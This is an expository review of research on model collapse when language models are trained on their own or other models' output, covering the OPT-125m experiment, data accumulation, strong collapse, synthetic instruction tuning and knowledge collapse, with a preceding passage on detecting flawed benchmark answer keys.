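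The best independent support comes from Truong and colleagues, who used a closely related method. They flagged questions that models with higher scores on the rest of the benchmark were no more likely to answer correctly. Human experts then reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. In the best case, 84% of the flagged questions were flawed. That is lower than 95%, but people made the judgements, including two medical professionals for the medical questions.

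### Errors that strong models share

The method assumes that stronger models give answers closer to the truth. Like ERI, it misses an error in the answer key when all the models make the same error. If the key is correct but the models share an error, the key looks wrong.

The method flagged 6 of the 165 items in GPQA Diamond. Land and Bikel counted all six as false alarms because experts had written and checked the questions. On these items, weak models seem to guess, while strong ones seem to converge on a plausible wrong option. Nobody rechecked the six answer keys, so some of them could still be wrong.

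Several studies suggest that shared errors are common among language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both miss a multiple-choice question, they choose the same wrong option far more often than chance, especially if both are accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

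These studies treat the answer key as correct, so some of the errors that models appear to share may be errors in the key. *From Small to Large* tried to separate the two. All twelve models missed 107 of its medical questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models agreed on another answer. Claude Opus 5.5 then examined the questions without seeing the models' answers, and a second reviewer defended the published key. The key was doubtful in 59 of the 94 cases (63%). In the other 35, the models had probably made the same mistake. The audit also relied on a model, so its figures are uncertain, but they suggest that when models agree on an answer that differs from the key, that justifies checking the key but not changing it automatically.

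Items on which all models agree need separate treatment because they can't be used to tell whether stronger models behave differently from weaker ones. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 items on which every model, apart from the reward models, gave the same answer. On 27 of these, all the models rejected the key. Land and Bikel read each one and judged 22 keys wrong and 5 subjective. Four of the wrong keys belong to variants of one fraction problem, in which the reference answer miscopies the expression but still reaches the right result.

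On the remaining 1,658 items, every model's answer matched the key. Most of these are probably easy questions with correct keys, and many are safety prompts on which one answer is clearly better. But if a key contains a mistake that all the models have learned, such as an outdated engineering standard, the item will also be in this group, and no analysis of the models' answers can reveal the mistake.

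## A small language model trained on its own output

An experiment by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made the danger of training models on earlier models' output widely known. They described the experiment in a preprint, *The Curse of Recursion* (May 2023). They first called the effect "model dementia", but renamed it "model collapse" after people told them that the first name trivialised the illness. Nature published a revised version, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (July 2024). The journal's *Author Correction* (2025) replaced one Greek letter in the mathematics and changed none of the results.

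### What the term covers

Shumailov and colleagues define model collapse as a "degenerative process affecting generations of learned generative models", in which the output of one generation pollutes the training data of the next. In early collapse, a model loses information about the rare cases in the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less. For example, a model trained to write restaurant reviews might stop mentioning Georgian restaurants in early collapse and describe the same pizzeria in almost every review in late collapse.

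They name three sources of error that can build up over the generations:

- *Statistical approximation error* arises because each model sees a finite sample. It is the main source, and it would disappear with unlimited data.
- *Functional expressivity error* arises when a model cannot represent the true distribution. If someone fits a single bell curve to the heights of toddlers and adults, it peaks at around 130 cm, where there are hardly any people. On its own this error occurs only once, because the next model's training data really do follow a single bell curve.
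- *Functional approximation error* comes from the training procedure, which may miss the best fit even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

### Why rare words disappear

The mathematics is simplest for a model that only counts words. Suppose the word "quokka" appears once in a text of 1,000 words, so the model gives it a probability of 1/1000. The model then generates 1,000 words at random, and the next model counts those. An item with probability *q* is missing from *M* samples with probability

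(1 − *q*)^*M*

For "quokka" this is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. If the word is missing, the next model gives it a probability of zero and no later model can produce it. A word that makes up 1% of the text goes missing only about once in 23,000 tries.

The process has no bias against rare words. "Quokka" also has a 26% chance of appearing two or more times, and its expected count in the next generation is still one. But while later generations can reverse other changes in the count, they can't bring back a word that has disappeared. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) points out that this is exactly the Wright–Fisher model of genetic drift, which biologists use to explain why rare gene variants vanish from small populations by chance.

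The losses continue until one word is left, after which the others cannot return. In any mixture of words, there is some chance that all *M* samples are the same word. That chance may be tiny, but it never falls below a fixed minimum, so this must eventually happen if the loop runs for ever. In practice, the vocabulary shrinks one word at a time and reaches a single word much sooner.

Luck decides which word survives, but common words have better odds. Each word's expected share stays the same from one generation to the next, and its final share is either 0 or 1, so its chance of being the survivor must equal its original share. A word that makes up 5% of the original text has a 5% chance of ending up as the whole language. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove this in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*

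### How long forgetting takes

Complete collapse is slow. Seddik and colleagues measure variety by the probability that two randomly generated words differ, and show that this probability falls on average by a fraction 1/*M* in each generation. With *M* = 1,000 samples per generation, it takes about 693 generations to halve. They prove that the expected time until only one word remains is at least proportional to *M* and at most proportional to *M*², and their simulations suggest it is close to the lower bound.

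Individual words can vanish long before that. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, show that a word that appears λ times in the original text survives *k* generations with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−λ/*k*)

| Appearances in the original text | Minimum chance of surviving 1 generation | 10 generations | 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
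| 1 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

A word that appears ten times as often takes about ten times as long to disappear. Suresh and colleagues also tested models that predict a word from the few words before it, using Wikipedia text and a million generated tokens (words or parts of words) per generation. Their formula, derived for single words, also fitted these models closely. They conclude that relatively frequent words and phrases might take very many generations to disappear.

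That is reassuring for a common word like "the" but less so for a rare fact. Seddik and colleagues note that a language model learns separately what follows each context, and most contexts have few examples. The word "quokka" may appear thousands of times in a training set, while a sentence giving one zoologist's birthday may appear only once.

Neural networks also differ from the counting model because they give some probability to word sequences they have never seen, so a lost item can return. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) compared small networks with the Wright–Fisher prediction. The networks that generated sequences lost variety more slowly than predicted, but they also retained false variants that were not in the original data.

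### The same loop with a bell curve

Now suppose the data are adult heights that follow a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. Each generation works as follows:

1. The current model, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, generates *M* heights.
2. The next model takes the average of those heights as its mean.
3. It takes their sample variance, Σ(*x* − average)² / (*M* − 1), as its σ².

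With 1,000 heights, the new mean typically differs from the old one by σ/√*M*, or about 0.3 cm. The next generation starts from the new mean, so its error adds to the first. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes recursive training in general as this kind of random walk. Nothing pulls the estimate back towards 170 cm, and the steps would be zero only with infinitely many samples.

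The spread, by contrast, usually shrinks. Each generation multiplies σ² by a random factor, and although these factors average exactly 1, their product usually falls below 1 over many generations. For example, a quantity that rises by 50% in one round and falls by 50% in the next ends at 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of its original value. The factors here are much closer to 1, so the decline is slow.

The theorem in the Nature paper covers original data from any distribution, provided the first sample has some variance. If each generation fits a Gaussian to a fixed number of samples from the last one, then as the number of generations grows:

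- the variance goes to zero with probability 1;
- the expected squared distance from the original distribution goes to infinity.

For two bell curves, the squared distance is the squared difference between their means plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. A distribution can shrink to a point while the average distance grows without limit, because the average is dominated by a few rare runs in which the spread grows and the mean moves very far. In *Context Collapse*, Ott (2026) shows that the distance settles at a finite value in almost every run. The theorem therefore doesn't mean that a typical model drifts away without limit.

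Suresh and colleagues also give a rate. The probability that the standard deviation still exceeds some value ε after *k* generations is at most

(σ₀/ε) · exp(−*k*/(4*M* − 1))

where σ₀ is the standard deviation of the first sample. They summarise this as the spread reaching zero after roughly as many generations as there are samples in each. That describes how the time grows with *M* and is not an exact deadline. With 1,000 heights per generation, the standard deviation would typically still be about 6 cm after 1,000 generations, and would need about 4,600 to fall to 1 cm.

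A different way of fitting the data can even make the spread grow. In *A Note on Shumailov et al. (2024)*, Borji (2024) started with data from two bell curves and a flat block, then repeatedly fitted the data by placing a small bell curve on every point. Each round blurred the data slightly, and after 30 rounds the separate groups had merged into one wide hump. The distance from the original kept growing by one measure but often levelled off after the first rounds by another, so the choice of measure can affect whether a loop seems to have stabilised.

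### The experiment with OPT-125m

OPT-125m is a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Shumailov and colleagues did not train it from scratch. They fine-tuned the finished model, which means they trained it further, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about two million tokens. They then ran this loop:

1. They cut the original training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the fine-tuned model write the next 64 tokens after each block.
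2. They fine-tuned the next model on this output, which was as large as the original dataset.
3. They repeated both steps up to generation 9, always using the original blocks as prompts.

The model generated its continuations with five-way beam search. At each step, this method extends the five most probable partial continuations and keeps the five most probable results. At the end, it outputs the most probable one.

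To measure the damage, Shumailov and colleagues used perplexity on the original wikitext2 test set. Perplexity shows how poorly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) · Σ ln *p*)

where *N* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 1/34, its perplexity is 34, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

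OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real text. Training on generated text, with no original data kept, then made it worse by what the paper calls "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This is almost certainly the size of the increase, not a rise from 20 to 28, because the starting value was 34 and the published graph runs from 35 to 60. The later models would then have had a perplexity of roughly 54 to 62, much worse than 34 but still far better than 115, so they had learned a good deal about Wikipedia from machine-written text.

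In another version, the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original data into every generation. They report only minor degradation, and the graph for this version runs from 32 to 42. These models also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original data may not account for the whole difference. The researchers ran each version five times with different random seeds.

The best-known result is a set of continuations of one prompt, a passage about the builders of medieval church towers. Generation 0 continued with a paragraph on revival architecture. By generation 5 the model was listing languages, and generation 9 described a place with large populations of "black @-@ tailed jackrabbits", followed by white-, blue-, red- and yellow-tailed ones. (The "@-@" is how wikitext2 writes a hyphen.) This is a single example, and even generation 0 contradicted itself, describing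 an 18th-century church that "dates from the late 19th century".

Repetition, as in the jackrabbit text, is not the whole cause of the degradation. Shumailov and colleagues penalised repetition and ran the loop again, and perplexity doubled compared with the original runs. This happened because the model avoided repeats by choosing less suitable words, which the next model then learned. The test does not show what would have happened if the model had written less repetitive text in the first place, for example by choosing words at random according to their probabilities.

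### Why the test set has to stay fixed

The heights example shows why the original test set was essential. A developer can compare each model either with the previous one, which produced its training data, or with the original population. The expected squared distance from the previous model is σ²/*M* for the mean plus about σ²/(2*M*) for the standard deviation, or about 1.5σ²/*M* in total. With *M* = 1,000 heights and a standard deviation of 10 cm, this is 0.15 cm², a typical distance of 0.4 cm, and it is the same in every generation.

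Measured against the original, the errors add up. After *n* generations the expected squared distance is about 1.5*n*σ²/*M*, as long as *n* is much smaller than *M*:

| Generation | Typical error against the previous generation | Typical error against the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 cm | 0.4 cm |
| 10 | 0.4 cm | 1.2 cm |
| 100 | 0.4 cm | 3.9 cm |

A developer who tested each model only on held-out samples of its own training data would see a good fit every time. Over many generations, the fit would usually improve, because successive models differ less as the spread of their output shrinks. They agree most closely when almost all the variety is gone.

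Larger samples can limit the drift, but the sample size has to grow quickly from one generation to the next. If generation *i* uses 1,000 × *i*² heights, the typical error against the original never exceeds about 0.5 cm, but generation 100 requires ten million heights.

The original model is not an adequate substitute for the original data as a reference. Shumailov and colleagues used the first fine-tuned model to score text from later generations. The number of passages with low perplexity, meaning those highly predictable to the first model, grew over the generations, but so did the number of passages that the first model would almost never have produced. Someone who looked only at the typical passage's score could have concluded that the text was improving.

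The preprint reports a similar result for an image model trained on handwritten digits. By generation 20 its pictures looked like a blend of all the digits, but the original model's encoder placed them ever closer to the centre of what it had learned, as if they were unusually typical examples. An LLM judge could make the same mistake if it rewards predictable text.

The same problem can affect benchmarks. If maintainers replace old test questions with model-written ones, the test set and the models can drift away from the original data together, and scores may stay steady as they do. A fixed test set also has a drawback. Language and facts change, so a model may do worse on old text because it has learned newer material. That was not an issue in this experiment, since no new human text entered the loop.

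Perplexity is also an average over all tokens, so even a fixed test set may barely register a few false facts in fluent text.

### How much the experiment says about current models

OPT-125m is tiny compared with today's leading models, which Hodel and West (2025) estimate have trillions of parameters in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*. They ran a similar loop with OPT-125m and a version with 350 million parameters, and tested both on the original wikitext2 test set. The larger model started out better but deteriorated more when it trained only on its own output. Greater size therefore doesn't obviously protect a model, although 350 million parameters is still very small.

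Hodel and West also split the data among several copies of the model, pooled the copies' output and redivided it for the next round. A single model did best at first, but the four-model setup had the lowest average perplexity over ten rounds. This suggests that a loop with many different models may degrade more slowly than a loop with one.

Shumailov and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, because training a large model from scratch many times would have used too much energy. Starting from an already trained model limits how much each generation can change. In the preprint, they reported that fine-tuning showed only early signs of collapse. Collapse might be worse with training from scratch, but this experiment can't be used to estimate how much worse.

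The experiment's most important design choice was to generate text with beam search. In the mathematical theory, each model's output is a random sample, so rare words disappear only by chance. Beam search selects for the most probable text, so it removes rare words systematically. The experiment therefore does not test the theory directly, and the damage may come largely from this method of selecting words.

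Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) tested this in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*. They fine-tuned two small models, GPT-2 and the newer SmolLM2, on wikitext2 and ran the loop with six ways of choosing words. The table gives perplexity on the original test set at generation 0 and generation 9:

| How the model chooses the next token | GPT-2 | SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|
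| Always the most probable | 29 → 83 | 13 → 90 |
| Five-way beam search | 29 → 78 | 13 → 89 |
| At random from the 50 most probable | 29 → 48 | 13 → 19 |
| At random from the most probable tokens that together reach 95% | 29 → 49 | 13 → 22 |
| At random, slightly favouring probable tokens | 29 → 45 | 13 → 24 |
| At random, using the model's own probabilities | 29 → 59 | 13 → 15 |

Beam search raised SmolLM2's perplexity by about 76 points, while purely random choice raised it by only 1.4. Drayson and colleagues call the collapse under beam search unrealistic. They included the method partly because Shumailov and colleagues had used it. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that conversational and creative systems have largely abandoned beam search.

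GPT-2's perplexity doubled despite random sampling, possibly because older models give too much probability to implausible words. If 3% of the probability at each step goes to such words, a 500-token text will almost certainly contain at least one, and the model then continues from its own mistake. How well a model's probabilities match real text may therefore matter as much as how it chooses words.

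Shumailov and colleagues also used all the generated text without checking its quality. They specify that "indiscriminate" use of such text causes collapse. Developers normally filter their data, and Drayson and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained on selected synthetic text did about as well as those trained on the original human text. The main version of the experiment also discarded all the original text after the first generation, which developers have no obvious reason to do.

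## Whether keeping the original data prevents collapse

Developers who scrape the web for a new model normally add the new pages to the text they already have. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested the training loop in two ways. Under *replacement*, each model trains only on the output of the model before it, as in the main OPT-125m experiment. Under *accumulation*, each model trains on the original data plus the output of every earlier model.

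### Stories, molecules and faces

The language models had 9 million to 125 million parameters and trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories with about 470 million tokens. Each generation was a new model trained from scratch, whereas Shumailov and colleagues had only fine-tuned a pretrained one. Each model then generated as much text as TinyStories contains. The results below are perplexities, converted from the losses in the paper. Generation 1 trained only on the original stories.

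| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulation | Generation 4, replacement | Generation 10, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million | 6.2 | 5.7 | 10.9 | 18.4 |
| The same, favouring probable words | 6.2 | 5.8 | 337 | about 19,000 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 7.8 | 7.0 | 15.2 | – |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 6.7 | 5.8 | 12.4 | – |
| Llama 2, 125 million | 5.5 | 4.9 | 9.3 | – |

Replacing the original data with model output made every model worse, and the damage was severe when text generation favoured probable words. Beam search had a similar effect on the models that Drayson and colleagues tested. Keeping the original data and adding model output to it prevented the damage in every case.

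Accumulating data improved the scores slightly, but this doesn't show that the models learned anything new from the generated stories. The training set grows with each generation, so later models take more training steps. When the 9-million-parameter model trained on only a fifth of TinyStories, its perplexity was 12.9 after one pass. Accumulating three batches of generated stories reduced this to 9.8, while training on the original stories for three passes reduced it to 7.3.

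Gerstgrasser and colleagues also checked whether accumulation works only because the training set is larger. They replaced all the data in each generation but let the synthetic set grow to the same size as the accumulated one. The 9-million-parameter model then reached a perplexity of 8.8 in generation 4, better than the 10.9 under ordinary replacement but much worse than the 5.7 under accumulation.

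The "real" text in this experiment was synthetic, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories. The experiment therefore measures how far small models drift from the writing of larger ones. Kindergarten-level stories also contain few of the rare words and facts that a loop should lose first. In generation 4, a quarter of the accumulated text was still original, so the table doesn't show what happens when the original share becomes tiny.

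The researchers repeated the comparison with a model that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules, starting from 40,000 examples. Its error stayed roughly constant over eight generations when new synthetic data was added to the existing data. When synthetic data replaced the existing data, the error rose sharply in the first generation trained on it and changed little afterwards.

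The result was weaker for a model that generates pictures of faces. It ended up drawing essentially one face under replacement, and its error still rose with each generation under accumulation, though much more slowly. The faces it drew under accumulation still differed in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared, which resembles early collapse. The model could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph of someone wearing them, but it had almost stopped drawing them unprompted.

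### Why the error stops growing

The heights example shows why accumulation helps. Suppose nine equal batches of heights have accumulated, and a model uses their average as its mean. It generates a tenth batch of the same size, whose average differs from that mean by a random error of 0.3 cm. If the new batch replaces the earlier data, the next model's mean moves by the full 0.3 cm. Under accumulation, the new batch is only a tenth of the data, so the mean moves by 0.03 cm.

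Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the corresponding result for linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of *d* inputs. The first model learns from *T* real examples whose answers contain random noise with variance σ². In each later generation, the latest model supplies new answers for the same inputs, with fresh noise. The expected squared error of the first model is

*E*₁ = σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1)

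Independent errors add up as squares, so the error after *n* generations is:

- *E*₁ × *n* under replacement, which an earlier paper by Dohmatob and colleagues had proved;
- *E*₁ × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*) under replacement with a growing synthetic set;
- *E*₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) under accumulation.

The last sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The middle one has no limit but grows only like the logarithm of *n*. If *E*₁ is 0.1, the errors are:

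| Generation | Replacement | Growing synthetic set | Accumulation | The same amount of real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.155 | under 0.01 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.52 | 0.163 | under 0.001 |

A purely synthetic dataset that grows in proportion to *n* grows slightly too slowly to keep the error bounded. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* shows that just faster growth can be enough, although some kinds of estimate need the dataset to grow faster than *n*².

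In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) showed that keeping the original data as synthetic data accumulates can also prevent collapse in a much broader class of models. They studied maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the parameters that make the training data most probable and is the basis of language-model pretraining. Under certain conditions, including that the probabilities change smoothly with the parameters, accumulation keeps the estimate close to the truth even as the share of real data approaches zero. Each generation must add enough examples, but the number needed grows very slowly with the number of generations.

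Barzilai and Shamir also proved that accumulation can fail without such conditions. They constructed models that learn almost perfectly from real data but have a substantial chance of going badly wrong in the next generation, while half of the training data are still real. These models are artificial, and Barzilai and Shamir believe that neural networks mostly satisfy their conditions, at least approximately. Still, the counterexamples show that keeping the original data is not always enough to prevent collapse.

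### Strong model collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) seem to contradict all this in *Strong Model Collapse*, where they conclude that collapse can occur when as little as 1% of the training data is synthetic. They studied a single round of training, again with linear regression, on real data mixed with synthetic data that followed a slightly different rule.

Suppose each extra square metre adds €3,000 to the price of a flat, but the synthetic data add €3,300. A model that trains on a very large mixture learns the weighted average of the two rules. If half the data are synthetic, it learns €3,150. If 1% are synthetic, it learns €3,003, and no amount of further data in the same proportions will remove the last €3. In the paper's terms,

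test error ≈ *B* + *V* + ζ

where *B* and *V* are the usual errors from bias and variance, which shrink as the training set grows. The extra term ζ approaches the square of the synthetic share times the squared error of the synthetic rule. With 1% synthetic data, this minimum is one ten-thousandth of the error from training on synthetic data alone.

Dohmatob and colleagues use "collapse" to mean that larger training sets stop improving the model. Their theorem shows that a minimum error exists, but it can be very low. A developer would notice it only once the other errors had become even smaller. Giving synthetic data less weight lowers the minimum but removes it only if that weight falls to zero.

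The theory also predicts that poor synthetic data harms larger models more, though this pattern can reverse once a model has more parameters than training examples. Dohmatob and colleagues supported the theory with experiments on simple image models and GPT-2. The GPT-2 models trained on an imitation of TinyStories written by the language model Mixtral, so here too the "real" text was machine-generated.

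The regression table shows how both papers can be right. By generation 100, the accumulating model has 100 times as much data as the first one, but its error has risen from 0.1 to 0.163. The same amount of real data would have reduced the error to under 0.001. Gerstgrasser and colleagues don't count this as collapse because the error stays bounded, but it is collapse as Dohmatob and colleagues define it, because the extra data brought no improvement. Accumulation can therefore protect a developer from a much worse model, even if it doesn't make newly scraped text as useful as human writing.

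### Eight definitions of collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, some of which used several at once. Applied to the accumulation results above, these definitions give different verdicts:

| Collapse means that | Did it happen under accumulation? |
|---|---|
| Test error rises drastically | No |
| Test error is at all higher than with the real data alone | Yes for regression and faces, no for stories |
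| Test error grows without limit | No for regression; uncertain for faces |
| Variety shrinks towards zero | No |
| Additional data help less than real data would | Yes for regression |
| Whole groups of cases vanish or blend together | No sign of it |
| Rare cases disappear | Partly, as glasses vanished from faces |
| The model produces things unlike any real data | Not measured |

Researchers have even drawn opposite conclusions from the same graph. In a 2023 experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, the error of a model that generates faces doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the graph as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

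Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions depend on developers discarding their old data, which they rarely do. Meta's training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3. Schaeffer and Koyejo also worked on the 2024 paper, so they were not neutral in this dispute. But the team accepts that the loss of rare cases is a real danger, which the experiment with faces supports. Their advice to name the specific failure is useful whichever side is right, because a model can have a low average error and still lose rare cases.

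### How much real data is enough?

News reports in June 2026 suggested that preventing collapse might take almost no real data. Caswell (2026) wrote in *The internet is full of AI slop* that "even tiny amounts" of human data may prevent it. A French report, *Comment empêcher l'effondrement des IA ?* (2026), said that a single human example among a large amount of artificial data was enough. These reports covered research published in Physical Review Letters, which had appeared a year earlier as the preprint *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025).

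The paper covers exponential families, a class of fairly simple statistical models that includes coin flips and bell curves. In its loop, the outside example arrives in every generation, so 100 generations need 100 of them. The proof also shows only that the model keeps some variety, which is much less than staying accurate. If *m* outside examples arrive in each generation, the long-run probability of finding the model in a given state is proportional to

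exp(−2*m* · *D*)

where *D* measures how far the model's distribution is from the real one. The number of synthetic examples does not appear in the formula, which assumes that it is very large.

Take a model of a fair coin that trains on a million of its own flips in each generation. Without outside data, it eventually predicts only heads or only tails. With *m* fresh flips of the real coin per generation, the formula gives these typical long-run errors in the model's probability of heads:

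| Real flips per generation | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29 percentage points |
| 10 | 11 points |
| 100 | 3.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1.1 points |

With one real flip per generation, the model's probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The model has avoided collapse, but its estimate carries no information about the coin. A hundred real flips per generation, still only 0.01% of the data, make the estimate fairly accurate.

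Jangjoo and colleagues also found that regularisation, a standard technique that pulls parameters towards preset values, can prevent collapse without outside data. But the preset values then determine where the model ends up, so it can keep its variety and still be wrong. In one of their examples, regularisation did not prevent collapse, but adding a little outside data did.

The researchers did not filter any data or use a held-out test set. They checked their formula against simulations of up to ten million generations. They warn that large neural networks have far more parameters than the models their theory covers, and according to the French report, tests on large commercial models have yet to be done. *Lost in Retraining* is good evidence that a small, steady supply of real data matters more than its share suggests, but it doesn't establish a safe amount for a language model. *Reviewing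 Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that the safe share of synthetic data depends on the task, and that training is more stable if every round keeps a meaningful share of real data.

A study in npj Artificial Intelligence tested a training method meant to raise that limit. Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, explains that the method gives less weight to words the model already predicts with great confidence. Generated text contains too many such words, so ordinary training strengthens patterns that are already too strong. The method does not check or remove any text. In tests that varied the mix of original and synthetic material, the proportion of synthetic data could be more than 2.3 times as high before models showed signs of collapse. That multiple means little without the starting proportion, since a rise from 4% to 9% would matter much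 less than one from 40% to 92%.

### Networks of models

On the real web, models learn from one another's output as well as their own. Wu and colleagues represent this as a network in which arrows show who learns from whom. They say that a model collapses if its error becomes much larger than it would be with the same amount of natural data. In this network, which is a simplified version of their example, every model retrains in each round on fresh data from its sources:

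| Model | Learns from | Collapses? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Human data | No |
| B | Model A only | No |
| C | Its own output only | Yes |
| D | Human data and model C | Yes |

Model B stays accurate without training on human data directly because it learns from the output of model A, which does train on human data. Model D collapses even though it trains on human data directly, because it also trains on the output of model C, whose errors grow without limit. In linear regression, if half of D's data come from C, about a quarter of C's squared error carries over to D, so D's error also grows without limit.

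A developer in D's position would have to remove C's output or steadily reduce its share. More generally, every source in the network needs a path back to stable data, which can be human text or the output of a model that no longer changes. Wu and colleagues proved the result for linear regression and a broader class of statistical models, measuring error against the true population, and ran further experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard collections of real images. They assume that models use whatever they receive without filtering it. On the web, developers filter what they collect and old pages remain online, but the example of model D shows why access to human data is not always sufficient.

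### Instruction tuning with verified answers

Developers also use synthetic data for instruction tuning, the stage at which a model learns to answer questions and follow requests. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) had five small open models write new training questions over five rounds. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini checked the answers and put them in a standard form. The researchers kept all the human data and retrained the same base model on the growing collection each round.

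The held-out tests were the existing benchmarks GSM8K, MMLU-Pro, MATH and GPQA, and the table gives the average accuracy over all four. Self-Instruct is an established method in which a model writes new tasks from a few examples, and KITE is the researchers' own method.

| Model | Before tuning | Human data only | Human data + Self-Instruct | Human data + KITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 71.1% | 71.9% | 71.5% | 72.9% |
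| Qwen-3-1.7B | 59.5% | 60.7% | 60.0% | 61.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.3% | 47.5% | 46.7% | 48.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.5% | 44.6% | 43.9% | 45.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 57.2% | 58.5% | 57.6% | 59.2% |

No model fell below its starting point, as one would expect when the human data stay in the training set. But every model did worse when trained on human data plus Self-Instruct questions than on human data alone, even though gpt-5-mini had checked the answers. A model learns little from a repetitive or badly chosen question, even if the answer is correct.

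The averages can also hide losses in particular skills. After tuning on accumulated synthetic data, Llama-3-8B improved at some types of GSM8K problem it already handled well, such as those about money, but became worse at algebra and scheduling, where it was already weak. KITE is meant to counter this by estimating which skills a model lacks and requesting questions that need them. It then samples several answers to each question and keeps the questions on which the model's plausible answers disagree moderately, since these are neither too easy nor too hard.

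KITE beat human data alone by 0.7 to 1.0 points. These are small gains on tests with known errors, such as GSM8K. On GPQA, Qwen-3-4B gained half a point, which is one question if the researchers used the 198-question Diamond version. More convincingly, Llama-3.2-3B kept improving for nine rounds, though by less each time. Qwen-3-4B also did better on harder mathematics competitions that were not used in training.

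Luo and colleagues acknowledge that gpt-5-mini passes some of its knowledge to the smaller models through the answers. The experiment therefore shows that models can keep improving on questions they write themselves if a stronger model supplies reliable answers. It does not show that a model can improve without such help, which is unavailable to a developer whose model is already the strongest.

### Training entirely on synthetic text

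*It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs and several European universities, describes models trained only on synthetic text. The researchers started with 58,698 Wikipedia articles, mostly from lists of important topics kept by Wikipedia's editors. They used examples from a much larger model to train one small model to write questions about a passage and another to answer them with the passage in view. These two small models then produced most of SYNTH, a collection of almost 80 billion tokens.

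Each factual answer starts from a real passage, which is the main protection against false content. For arithmetic, a program recalculates the solution whenever it changes the numbers in a problem. About a fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a cautious answer, so that the models do not learn to answer everything confidently.

The researchers tested the models on 22 multiple-choice and 8 open-ended tasks, most of them from existing benchmarks. Their 600-million-parameter SYNTH model scored 4.7 points below Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B on the multiple-choice tasks and 0.7 points below it on the open-ended ones, but had trained on far fewer tokens. They also trained two identical models, one on Wikipedia and the other on educational PDF files, then taught both to answer questions. The SYNTH model beat them by 16 to 17 points on the multiple-choice tasks and by 11 to 14 points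 on the open-ended ones.

That comparison probably exaggerates the value of synthetic text itself. SYNTH consists largely of questions, answers and reasoning, which closely resemble the tests, while the other two models were trained on only about 100 million tokens of such material. A model trained on SYNTH also gains abilities from the larger model that supplied the examples. Still, the result shows that a model trained entirely on synthetic data can be useful.

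SYNTH doesn't contradict the experiments in which models collapsed, because it is not a recursive loop. Its text is one or two steps away from human writing, like the output that model B receives in the network above, and the Wikipedia articles it starts from stay fixed. But those articles cover a limited range, and the SYNTH models did much worse than competing models on tests of broad web knowledge, most of which the articles didn't contain.

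## Facts that fail while the prose stays fluent

A model can lose factual accuracy before it loses fluency, and average perplexity may barely reflect the loss. Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) call this *knowledge collapse* in their workshop paper, *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, and describe the fluent but inaccurate model as "confidently wrong".

### The experiment and its three stages

Keisha and colleagues repeatedly retrained Gemma 3 1B, Google's billion-parameter model, on 8,000 passages of 64 tokens from WikiText-2. In each generation they replaced 25%, 50% or 100% of the passages with text generated by the previous model, then trained for half a pass over the mixture. They tested every generation on 100 questions from each of five MMLU subjects: global facts, world religions, geography, US history and world history. For most tests they removed the letters A to D but still listed the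 four answers.

They describe three stages:

| Stage | Accuracy | Form of the answers | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge preservation | High | As requested | High |
| Knowledge collapse | Falling | As requested | Still high |
| Instruction-following collapse | 28% or less, where guessing gives 25% | Rambling, repetitive or garbled | Very low |

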